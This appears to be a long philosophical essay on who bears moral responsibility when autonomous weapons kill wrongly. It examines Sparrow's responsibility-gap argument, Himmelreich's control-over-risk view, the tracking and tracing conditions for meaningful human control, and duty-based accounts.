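Schieman is harsher on commanders. He thinks they can be to blame for incompetence as well as malice, and when Sparrow objects that blaming them for an autonomous weapon's choices would be unfair, he answers "so much the worse for fairness." This closes the gap, but only by giving up the requirement that Zając and Hart wanted to protect. Giving it up is easier to accept if the commander was incompetent than if she did everything anyone could have asked of her.

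A deeper difficulty with Sparrow's principle is that people blame a soldier rather than his commander partly because the soldier can bear blame. If a machine cannot, it is unclear why its choice should protect the commander. Sparrow notes that people hold whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths, both because the user should have expected civilians to die and because no one else is a plausible candidate. He suggests that neither reason may apply to an autonomous weapon. But he then rules out the machine and the designers, so the second reason seems to support holding the commander responsible after all. Whether the first does too depends on what she could foresee, which the artillery comparison already covered.

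Choosing a target therefore marks a threshold only if some agents can relieve others of responsibility even though they cannot be held responsible themselves. Sparrow thinks children are such agents.

### Child soldiers

A child soldier can plan and carry out an attack, but Sparrow thinks that a young enough child does not fully understand what killing means and so cannot be responsible for it. He argues that the commander does not control the child either. Sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child, unlike the bomb, makes decisions and so might do something else. When child armies kill civilians, Sparrow says, the civilians die "without anyone being responsible for their deaths".

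Sparrow uses the example to describe a scale. Things with little or no autonomy, such as a shell, are at the bottom, and if anyone is responsible for what they do, it is the person who deployed them. Full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions, are at the top. Agents in the middle are too independent for others to be responsible for what they do, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. The boundaries of this middle region are blurred. Sparrow expects weapons to become autonomous enough to enter it, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

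*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) accepts that the middle region exists. Its example is the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death.

Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers are a case in which nobody is responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, terrorised them, armed them and led them on attacks. Simpson and Müller find it obvious that Kony and those of his lieutenants who were old enough are responsible for the killings the children carried out. Because Kony wanted unjust killings, they add a milder case, in which someone gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone. The person who hands over the keys is negligent,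 and is responsible for the outcome even though the learner can *nearly* drive. They argue that generals and politicians who send out nearly autonomous robots are in the same position.

The two cases involving children show that an agent's place on Sparrow's scale doesn't settle whether anyone else is responsible for what it does, which is a flaw in the scale. Kony's soldiers could have been just as autonomous as the boys who killed James Bulger, but the adults differed. Kony armed children and sent them to kill, while the boys' parents did nothing of the kind and had no reason to expect a murder.

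Sparrow could answer that Kony is responsible for turning children into killers but not for each child's decision to shoot a particular villager. His footnote on shared responsibility allows for this answer, but the answer is not very convincing. It would also weaken his first premise, because if the villager's family can put Kony on trial for sending the child, they have someone who must answer for the death.

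He has a better answer in the driving example. Once the learner passes a test, responsibility for his driving moves from the instructor to him. But a robot might pass every test an army could devise and still be unable to bear responsibility for anything. If the army then uses it carefully, on a mission that suits it, nobody has been negligent. Kony and the reckless instructor are both at fault, so their cases are of little help in judging a commander who is not. Simpson and Müller partly accept this. They grant that such weapons can leave nobody *blameworthy* for a death, if the weapons are as reliable as they ought to be, but they deny that this makes using them wrong.

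Schieman suggests dealing with the middle region as societies deal with teenagers. The law lets them do some things that young children may not, but makes them wait for others, partly to protect everyone else. He wants commanders to be similarly cautious by giving a weapon less freedom than its abilities seem to justify. The American navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can fire without human approval, but crews generally reserve that mode for last-ditch defence. For more distant threats, it recommends targets and a person decides. Such limits reduce the number of deaths for which nobody seems responsible, but they do not establish who is responsible for the ones that still happen.

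### Where the argument stands now

Sparrow has since put much less weight on the argument. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he calls it controversial and suspects that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than he now assumes. He says that at least some weapons then in development would probably have no agency, and would arguably just carry out the intentions of whoever ordered their use. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, like someone who uses an autonomous weapon, does not know whom she will kill, yet people still regard the killing as hers. On this view, a commander who uses a weapon like the Harpy is about as responsible as an artillery officer.

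He still applies the argument to more sophisticated machines. He thinks that even a machine that is not a full moral agent might have enough agency, or imitate it well enough, to make it doubtful that the commander's intention reaches the victim. But he now bases the case for a ban mainly on respect, arguing that sending robots to kill people is disrespectful partly because the idea provokes widespread public revulsion. His later exchange with Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves in *Ethics & International Affairs* was also about respect. Judging by their titles, none of the journal articles he lists up to 2025 in *Publications* is a reply to Simpson and Müller.

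Other writers still use the original argument. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, rules out the programmer, the machine and the commander as responsible, but concludes that armed forces should limit autonomous weapons rather than give them up. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" where humans lack meaningful control. Matthias has turned his attention to large companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple. This is compatible with his doubts about individual programmers, because a company can decide whether to sell a machine even if none of its engineers can predict what the machine will do.

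Opponents now tend to look at the institutions around the weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap results from deliberate or negligent institutional choices and is not inherent in the technology. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that wars fought by humans already leave some wrongs that nobody answers for, but says people should not accept this as inevitable. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Sparrow could agree about the decision but would dispute that the same person is responsible for everything that follows, at least if the weapon really chose whom to kill.

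## The argument that control over the risk is enough

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) takes a position between those of Sparrow and Wood (2024). Wood holds the commander responsible for everything that follows from a launch. Himmelreich agrees with Sparrow that people are responsible only for what they control, and that a commander does not control which people the weapon attacks. But she controls whether anyone faces a risk from it at all, and he argues that this is enough control for her to have to answer for the launch. Himmelreich is also the source of the case of the drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets.

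### What counts as control

Himmelreich calls his definition *robust tracking control*. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is an order she can give.
2. If she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

"Order" in the first clause is meant broadly and includes loading a machine-readable description of the mission. The second clause excludes luck. An officer who fires blindly into fog and hits a tank did not control whether she hit it, because in most similar situations the shell would have landed in a field. The third clause excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. It also means that making an outcome more likely does not amount to controlling it.

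None of the clauses refers to what the commander wants, so she can control an outcome she dreads, as long as it reliably follows her order. Himmelreich's argument needs this because the commander of the mistaken drone did not want the soldiers to die.

In Himmelreich's simplest case, a commander orders a weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, the bombing happens whenever she gives the order and never otherwise, so she controls the bombing. Himmelreich concludes that commanders sometimes control what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow could accept this and keep most of his position, because the commander picked the compound herself, and by most definitions a weapon that attacks a target a person has picked is not autonomous.

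### The strike and the risk

In a case closer to what worries people, a commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. While out of contact, the weapon finds a target that it must attack immediately or not at all, and attacks it. The target turns out to be legitimate. The commander does not control whether the weapon hits this target, because in similar situations the same order would lead it to hit another one, or none.

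Himmelreich calls the strike on this target a *particular outcome*. He contrasts it with a *probabilistic outcome*, which covers everything that might follow: the weapon is out on patrol and bombs some target or none. That outcome follows her order every time and never occurs without it, so she controls it.

His example of a random killer is meant to show that this kind of control matters. A man has two victims at his mercy and operates a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The man did not control whether victim 1 would die, since the machine could just as easily have killed victim 2, but he did control whether one of them would die. Nobody would excuse him just because the machine selected the victim.

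However, the commander's position differs slightly from the killer's. Somebody dies every time the killer uses his machine, whereas a drone on patrol may harm nobody. "It bombs some target or no target" is true of every flight, whether the drone never makes a mistake or attacks the wrong people half the time. On that description, the commander controls only whether the drone flies. To say that she controls a *risk*, we have to add how likely the drone is to kill the wrong people. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still belong to the probabilistic outcome.

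Suppose that each sortie (a single flight) carries a 2 percent chance of a wrongful killing, independently of the others. A commander who orders one sortie will probably kill nobody wrongly. If she orders 200, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is about 98 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and the expected number is four (200 × 0.02). She is then nearly in the killer's position, because she can be almost certain that someone will be wrongfully killed as a result of her orders, though she doesn't know who.

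Suppose that 200 lieutenants each order one sortie in a campaign that a general approved. Each lieutenant has created a 2 percent risk that somebody dies, and only the general has created a 98 percent risk. People higher up usually know less about any particular flight, but they may come closer to controlling whether somebody dies.

Even the general does not quite have robust tracking control over whether someone is wrongly killed during the campaign. The second clause requires the outcome to occur in *all* relevantly similar situations, and about two such campaigns in 100 would end without a wrongful killing. It would be strange if those two decided whether the general has control. Himmelreich allows that a nearly equivalent definition could use probabilities, and he does not settle which situations are relevantly similar. On a looser definition, the outcome might only have to be very likely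 with the order and very unlikely without it. The general would then control the outcome of the campaign in this respect, but a lieutenant would still not control whether someone is wrongly killed on his sortie. Both control the risk they create, since it exists if they give the order and not otherwise.

### Blame for the death or for the risk

A widow whose husband died while surrendering wants someone to answer for his death, and may not be satisfied with someone who answers for a 2 percent chance of it. Himmelreich anticipates this complaint and sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

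1. The commander does not control the particular strike.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular strike.

Some philosophers reject the first claim because they define control less strictly. Believers in moral luck reject the second. Himmelreich rejects the third. He thinks people are right that the commander must explain herself, but are less reliable judges of exactly what she must explain. She took a risk, and people often hold each other responsible for taking risks.

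Himmelreich uses the usual three-part definition of a responsibility gap, and by that definition his reply still leaves a gap. If the commander is responsible only for the risk, then nobody is responsible for the strike on these soldiers, although a pilot who chose to bomb them would be. Himmelreich suggests a way out when he discusses the random killer. The killer may be responsible for victim 1's death, even if he is responsible because he controlled whether one of the two died. The same could be true of the commander, but then it is no longer clear that Himmelreich rejects the third claim.

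Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, object to the definition itself. They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is better compared with a young child than with an adult, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does harm. On their view, people deserve blame for exposing others to too much risk. A drunk driver who causes an accident is to blame because he was too dangerous to be on the road, while a careful, sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes may do just as much harm without being to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some human flaws. So the commander's blame would depend on whether a 2 percent risk was too high for this mission, and on what she did to reduce it.

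This seems right about blame, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. If two equally careful commanders each launch one sortie, and only one of the drones kills surrendering soldiers, the commanders are equally blameworthy, or equally innocent, because both controlled the same risk. Himmelreich says in a footnote that he is not claiming that outcomes affect a person's responsibility.

But Himmelreich also thinks that a person may owe something because of how things turned out. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, who will otherwise die. The attempt fails, and the climber and a ranger are killed. Himmelreich thinks the team leader must answer for the decision even if it was reasonable, and may have to apologise to the people it harmed. If the rescue had succeeded, there would have been nobody to apologise to. It seems to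 follow that the commander whose drone killed the soldiers owes their families an explanation and her luckier colleague owes nobody one, even though neither is more to blame than the other.

The risk in the rescue is also easier to justify than the risk from the drone, because everyone on the mountain knew of the danger and the climber stood to gain from the attempt. The soldiers had not agreed to the risk from the drone and gained nothing from it, so their families can reasonably demand a better justification than the climber's family could. A commander who cannot give one is to blame for taking the risk. But her control over the risk does not show that she is to blame for killing these particular men, as she would be if she had picked them out herself.

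### Limits on the commander's choice

Himmelreich describes control as at most part of what makes someone responsible. He also limits his argument to commanders who have a real choice about whether to launch, in cases where only launching carries a risk of harm. That last condition excludes many wartime decisions. If a commander keeps her drone on the ground, she may have to send infantry to search the same valley, and soldiers make mistakes too. Suppose infantry patrols wrongly kill someone on 3 percent of their missions (again an invented figure). Sending the drone instead then reduces the danger to the people in the valley. The commander controls which of the two risks they face and should be able to explain her choice, but it is hard to see what anyone could blame her for.

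Another difficulty arises if a second commander would have launched the drone anyway. The people in the valley then face the same risk whatever the first commander does, so she fails the third clause. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that no two commanders are in charge of the same thing. He also offers his three clauses only as a sufficient condition for control, so failing one does not prove that she lacked it. But we can no longer use the clauses to show that she had control. An army could exploit this by keeping a willing substitute ready for every commander, so that each of the two could truthfully say the other would have launched.

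That cannot be enough to make both of them innocent. The natural reply is that the commander imposed the risk by launching the drone, and the substitute did not. She could have refused to launch it, even though her refusal would have saved nobody. This is a good reason to blame her for a reckless launch, but it depends on what she did rather than on any control over the danger.

Himmelreich sets aside the knowledge condition for most of his paper, then argues briefly that commanders will usually meet it. Anyone can foresee that a weapon might make mistakes. We expect more of people when the stakes are high and when their job is to make decisions that affect others. Armies will also test these weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. He admits that this argument is not conclusive.

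Knowing that a drone makes mistakes is probably not enough for a commander to decide responsibly whether to launch it. She also needs to know how often it makes them, because a drone with a 2 percent error rate and one with a 20 percent rate both make mistakes. Tests give her a useful figure only if the test conditions resembled those where she will use the drone. Himmelreich thinks that his argument extends to Sparrow's original case, in which the machine recognises the surrender and bombs the soldiers anyway, because this is another risk that the commander takes by launching. He is right about control, but engineers would find it much harder to estimate how often a machine will decide to murder prisoners than how often it will misread raised arms.

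*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. It helps to separate knowledge from control because a commander who launches an untested drone can have all the control over the launch that Himmelreich asks for without knowing how large a risk she is taking.

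### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, also says the commander exercises control by launching the weapon, but for a different reason. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button, and then cannot stop until it has built a car or failed to. In one version, the factory works as planned, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the car. In another, a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts, so the car differs from the design.

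Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they were carrying out a program that already allowed them to adapt. They could not refuse once someone had started them, whereas a person can stay in bed when the alarm goes off. He accepts that Sparrow's comparison with the parents of grown children probably fits a weapon's programmers, but denies that it fits the weapon's users. Children eventually act without anyone starting them, while a machine always needs its user to activate it and give it a task. On this view, a commander who activates a weapon meets the control condition because she could have left it off. She could also foresee that it might make mistakes, and she was the last person whose will contributed to the death.

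If Calderonio is right that the machine is not an agent, Sparrow cannot say that its choice relieves the commander of responsibility, but that does not show how much she controls. Someone who sets off an avalanche does not control which houses it buries, even though the avalanche has no will. Himmelreich reaches much the same conclusion as Calderonio while treating the weapon as a limited kind of agent, so the commander's control over the risk does not depend on whether the weapon is an agent.

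Calderonio is also inconsistent about how much responsibility comes with pressing the button. When he discusses the improvised car, he says that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible, especially if someone is hurt, because the person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. In his conclusion, he says that whoever presses the button takes on *full* responsibility for the output. The earlier remark is more plausible. The person chose to run the factory and should answer for the dangers he could have known about, but pressing the button does not put him at fault for everything unexpected that follows. Calderonio is inclined to hold the person responsible for harms that appear months or years later, but concedes that this fits poorly with the usual ideas of intent, fault and causation.

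Focusing on who activated the weapon can also pick out the wrong person. Suppose one crew switches on a ship's automatic gun and goes off duty. An hour later the gun turns towards an airliner, and the crew now on watch has plenty of time to switch it off but does nothing. The second crew had far more influence than the first over whether the passengers lived. Himmelreich's definition handles this case better because it also applies to orders to shut down. If the gun reliably shuts down when ordered to, the second crew controls whether the airliner survives.

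### How fear can act on the launch

A commander who controls the risk can meet Zając's sanction criterion before the launch, when she often has time to think about the sanctions she might face and can still decide not to launch the drone. After the launch, if she has no contact with the drone, fear of sanctions cannot lead her to spare anyone. So she meets the criterion for the risk but not for the particular strike.

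A commander can also do more than decide whether to launch. Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields. She can limit where and how long it searches, and require matching readings from several kinds of sensor before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks that control in the policy loop is what counts. This control takes competence, because a commander who does not understand the weapon cannot set sensible limits. He also excludes weapons that go on learning in the field.

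Wood also attributes authorship of *all* the outcomes to the people who use such weapons, although he accepts that nobody fully controls outcomes. This claims too much, because a commander who sets every sensible limit controls how likely a farmer's death is but cannot rule it out. Still, Wood's examples strengthen the argument from risk considerably, because they show that a commander can control the size of the risk as well as whether there is one.

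In the invented campaign, a commander who is afraid of prison might cut the number of sorties from 200 to 100. The expected number of wrongful killings would fall from four to two, but the chance of at least one would still be about 87 percent. If she instead kept all 200 sorties under limits that reduced the risk on each to 0.2 percent, the expected number would fall to 0.4 and the chance of at least one to about 33 percent. The limits would protect people much better than halving the campaign.

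What the army punishes could affect which of these the commander chooses. If it punishes commanders only when someone dies, one who launches a single sortie without setting limits has a 98 percent chance of escaping punishment. Punishing careless launches whether or not anyone dies would give her a reason to be careful every time, and her punishment would no longer depend on luck. But someone would have to inspect her decisions even when nothing went wrong, which armies may be reluctant to do.

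A willing substitute is also a problem for the sanction criterion. If a colleague will launch the drone whenever the first commander refuses, the first commander's fear of punishment does not prevent the launch. Each commander could then say that she fails the criterion because the other would have launched. But if the army threatens both of them and both refuse, the drone stays on the ground. The criterion gives a sensible answer in this case only if it considers how fear could affect everyone with the power to give the order.

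## The argument that the weapon must respond to human reasons

Most people would blame a commander for recklessly launching a drone, even if a colleague would have launched it had she refused. A theory that the philosophers John Fischer and Martin Ravizza developed in 1998 can explain why. They argue that responsibility requires *guidance control*, not the power to make things turn out differently. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned this idea into a test for weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

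### Guidance control

As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the theory in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, a person's way of deciding responds to reasons if it leads her to recognise the relevant ones in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street whom he could safely rescue and recognise that he ought to, but be unable to act on that reason because he cannot leave the house. By contrast, a commander who kills prisoners out of spite can act on good reasons if there are situations in which they would have stopped her. This capacity to respond to reasons is close to the one that the repaired version of Zając's condition requires.

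A person's way of deciding is *her own* if she believes, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. Victims of brainwashing don't meet this requirement, but someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter does, because she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza ask how a person would decide in other situations only to understand how her way of deciding works, so she need not be able to bring those situations about. Suppose a captain orders a drone to kill some prisoners, not knowing that a colonel has rigged the software to kill them whatever the captain orders. The captain could not have saved them, even under threat of prison. But he gave the order for his own reasons, and better reasons could have led him to give a different one, so he had guidance control over giving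 it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to give a clear meaning to *meaningful human control*, a phrase that many governments and campaigners had accepted without agreeing on what it required. They treat a weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act. A commander who lets a drone choose its targets has adopted it as a way of deciding, much as someone might adopt a coin toss, and how much control she has depends on what she adopted. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

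Under the tracking condition, a weapon must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the death. The idea comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, a weapon should detect children at the target if they are there, and not if they aren't. It should also change its behaviour when such facts change what the people behind it have reason to do. Himmelreich's robust tracking control also concerns other possible situations, but it requires the outcome to depend on the order rather than on reasons.

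A good record does not prove that a weapon tracks the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow. A drone in a trial might likewise spare every volunteer who pretends to surrender, but only because they all stand on the same parade ground. How reliable a system must be depends on its purpose, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not give a figure.

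Under the tracing condition, at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the weapon must meet both of these requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the weapon can do and the possible effects of using it.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of how the weapon affects the world and the role she occupies.

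The first requirement can be demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, whose list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon includes its accuracy, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take over its software. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that "understand" is still vague. It could mean knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. An officer probably needs something in between. She has to know when the weapon fails but doesn't need to know its code.

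### An officer whom nobody taught

A hypothetical drone stops attacking when people surrender. It recognises raised hands and white flags by day and night, and it has done well in varied trials. But it does not recognise surrender by people too badly wounded to lift their arms. The engineers describe this failure in a technical report, but the report never reaches the lieutenant who will use the drone, and her instructors do not mention the failure. She launches the drone at a trench that artillery has just shelled. It spares the soldiers who walk out with their hands up and kills three wounded men lying in the trench and shouting that they surrender.

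The drone meets the tracking condition, at least if that condition doesn't require perfection, because it responds to surrender in most circumstances and does so by detecting the right things. The lieutenant doesn't meet the tracing condition. She accepts that people may blame her for what the drone does, but she has no way of knowing about the failure. The engineers know about it but think decisions about using the drone are up to the officers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a very similar division between programmers and commanders, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements for tracing.

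This conclusion does not quite follow from their definition. The engineers may not feel responsible, but they can surely understand that others could blame them for not making sure the warning reached the people who needed it. If so, they meet both requirements. The gap appears only if the person must actually be aware that others will hold her responsible, and this stricter reading would let people escape responsibility by being complacent.

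In the reverse case, the lieutenant has excellent training, but her drone cannot recognise surrender. She knows this and does not want to kill anyone who surrenders, but she launches the drone because she expects the enemy to keep fighting. They surrender and the drone kills them. The tracing condition is met but the tracking condition is not, so the drone is not under meaningful human control. Yet the lieutenant seems easier to blame than her untaught counterpart, because she knew about the danger and accepted it.

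Suppose next that an officer chooses this drone *because* it will not stop for people who surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They say tracking holds because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are the wrong ones. By this standard, the murderous officer has meaningful control of the drone and the well-meaning one does not. The standard fairly describes whose wishes the drone carries out, but it does not excuse the well-meaning officer, who still has to answer for risking other people's lives.

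### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp thinks the tracking condition mixes up two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, such as an officer's mistaken belief that soldiers with raised hands are setting a trap. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that the soldiers have surrendered. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. People under hypnosis still act on beliefs and desires, but they can't respond to the facts that count against what they are doing. On this reading, the murderous officer's drone presumably fails the tracking condition after all.

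But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. The lives of the surrendering soldiers are a reason against the attack for the officer, the engineers and the minister alike. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-neutral*, as opposed to *agent-relative* reasons, such as a woman's reason to visit *her* mother. Knowing that a drone responds to an agent-neutral reason does not tell us which person controls it. Veluwenkamp imagines a system that counts as under control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, knowing that it followed this rule does not help identify who is responsible.

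Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Defenders of the tracking condition could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject classical utilitarianism and many related theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracking determine how a weapon should behave and tracing alone determine who is responsible. This proposal handles the case of the drone that ignores surrender better, because it holds both the murderous officer and the well-meaning one responsible, as both understood what the drone would do.

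### How much moral discernment a weapon needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 could not follow the legal reasoning about whom to attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. But they did not think a weapon needs a general capacity for moral understanding. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a projectile that aborts its attack when a child walks into the target building, which would require a good sensor but no moral understanding.

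Other reasons are much harder to build into a weapon. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan noticed a little girl herding goats around their position and reporting it to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target might have. The tracking condition is too easy to meet if a weapon only has to respond to the reasons its designers thought of. But if it must respond to everything a decent soldier would notice, no existing weapon is likely to meet the condition in places where people live.

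Kozlovski adds that reasons often do not single out one best choice. Suppose an enemy gun stands beside a clinic. One conscientious commander might destroy it and another might wait, and neither would be making a mistake. Designers could give each consideration a numerical weight, but Kozlovski doubts that correct weights always exist. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni De Sio, 2019) proposes ranking reasons from immediate ones, such as wanting to turn right, to more distant ones, such as getting home safely. A car would follow its driver's immediate wishes unless they conflicted with more distant reasons. The ranking would help if an officer's order to fire conflicted with a policy of sparing people who surrender, but it would not help much with the gun beside the clinic, where the difficulty is how to weigh the considerations.

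This also makes it harder for anyone to answer for the result. Kozlovski imagines a doctor whose computer system recommends giving an organ to patient A when giving it to patient B would have been just as reasonable. Naming one fact in A's favour does not explain the choice to B's family. An officer would have the same trouble explaining why her drone fired on the gun. She could much more easily explain why it spared people who were surrendering. The tracking condition therefore seems better suited to clear prohibitions than to judgments about acceptable harm.

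People can also make the task easier by limiting where they use a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot cope with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea does not have to recognise surrendering infantry. But someone has to understand and enforce these limits, which makes tracing more important.

### Control gaps

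Responsibility for wounding the three men could lie with an official who shortened the lieutenant's course by dropping the lesson on surrender, rather than with the lieutenant herself. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that any fitting blame for harm done by an autonomous machine is indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, and that if these people did nothing wrong, no one is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp conclude that there is no responsibility gap in either case.

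Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's later paper supports this with a short argument. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. The argument works against people who define a responsibility gap as fitting blame that nobody can bear. It is less effective against Himmelreich's definition, which does not require blame to be fitting, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks still need their comparison of machines with young children.

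They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when the causal control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. "Moral control" is their name for what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A weapon has a control gap if it exposes people to unacceptable risk. Its makers and regulators have a duty to close the gap and are to blame for leaving it open, even if nobody is hurt.

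Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap: turn the machine into a moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, add safety barriers or restrict its use. In the lieutenant's case, the army could teach her about the wounded, program the drone never to attack anyone lying still, or forbid its use on trenches that artillery has just hit. The last two measures would protect the wounded even if she never learned why they were necessary. But if the safety barrier failed even though everyone had been careful, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the deaths an accident for which nobody was to blame.

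The official's distance from the trench matters less for deterrence than for respect. Fear of punishment could still have made him keep the lesson, but he can tell the families little about why these three men died. Investigators may also be unable to find him. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp calls such difficulty in identifying the person to blame an *epistemic responsibility gap*.

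### Understanding the weapon without being able to stop it

A person who meets the tracing condition can expect others to blame her, which is a large part of what Zając means by moral sanction. But she may be unable to restrain the weapon. If the enemy jams a fully trained lieutenant's link to the drone after the launch, she can no more stop it than could the operator whose abort key did nothing, even though she understands exactly what mistake it is about to make. She still meets the tracing condition, but she met the sanction criterion only before the launch.

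A sergeant who maintains the drone may have had no choice even then. He has read the technical report and warned his superiors in writing without persuading them, and he has no authority to ground the aircraft. Because he is involved in operating the drone, he meets both requirements of the tracing condition as written. If tracing alone determines who is responsible, as Veluwenkamp proposes, he would be responsible for deaths he tried to prevent. The sanction criterion rightly excludes him, because fear of punishment could not have made him do anything more that would have helped.

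Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apparently wanted tracing to exclude such people too, since they write that it requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. Kozlovski reads tracing as also requiring suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible for the responsible person to act. On this fuller reading, tracing combines most of the sanction criterion with a knowledge condition, though the person's motive does not have to be fear.

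The knowledge condition matters when someone can stop a weapon but does not know that she needs to. If the untaught lieutenant had a live video feed and a working abort key, she would meet the sanction criterion, because fear of a court martial could make her press the key. But she has just watched the drone spare the men who walked out, so she would reasonably assume that it will spare the wounded too. Punishing her would be unfair unless she had reason to suspect that her training was incomplete. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. If something had made her doubt her training, fear of a court martial could at least have led her to ask what the drone does when people cannot raise their hands.

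## The argument that responsibility follows from assigned duties

The sergeant who warned his superiors about the drone had done his job. One of those superiors read the warning, or should have read it, and let the lieutenant fly the drone anyway. Most people would blame that superior, though he had no control over what happened at the trench, because he had a duty to act on such warnings and failed to. Several writers base responsibility for autonomous weapons on duties like his. They ask what each person was supposed to do before the weapon flew and whether they did it. On this view, a person can be responsible without having controlled the particular attack.

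### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller develop this idea in the most detail, starting with the example of a bridge. An engineer has to design the bridge to be strong enough, choose suitable materials and test them. A public official has to inspect the work, and drivers have to obey the posted weight limit. "Strong enough" means meeting a definite standard, such as lasting 100 years at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, through earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 and under vehicles of up to 5 tons. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of a system its *tolerance level*. Whoever sets the level has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the value of having one, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it.

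If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps investigators find the person at fault. A driver who took a 7-ton truck across is responsible. So is an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, and probably the official who approved her work. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no reason to know that it was too low, the responsibility is public. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if the river rises after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and if the money for a bridge that could withstand it would have done more good elsewhere.

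Simpson and Müller divide the work on an autonomous weapon in the same way. Public authorities must set the tolerance level and license only weapons that meet it. Engineers must build the weapon to that level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions for which the authorities approved it. If people die unjustly because one of these parties failed in its duty, that party is to blame.

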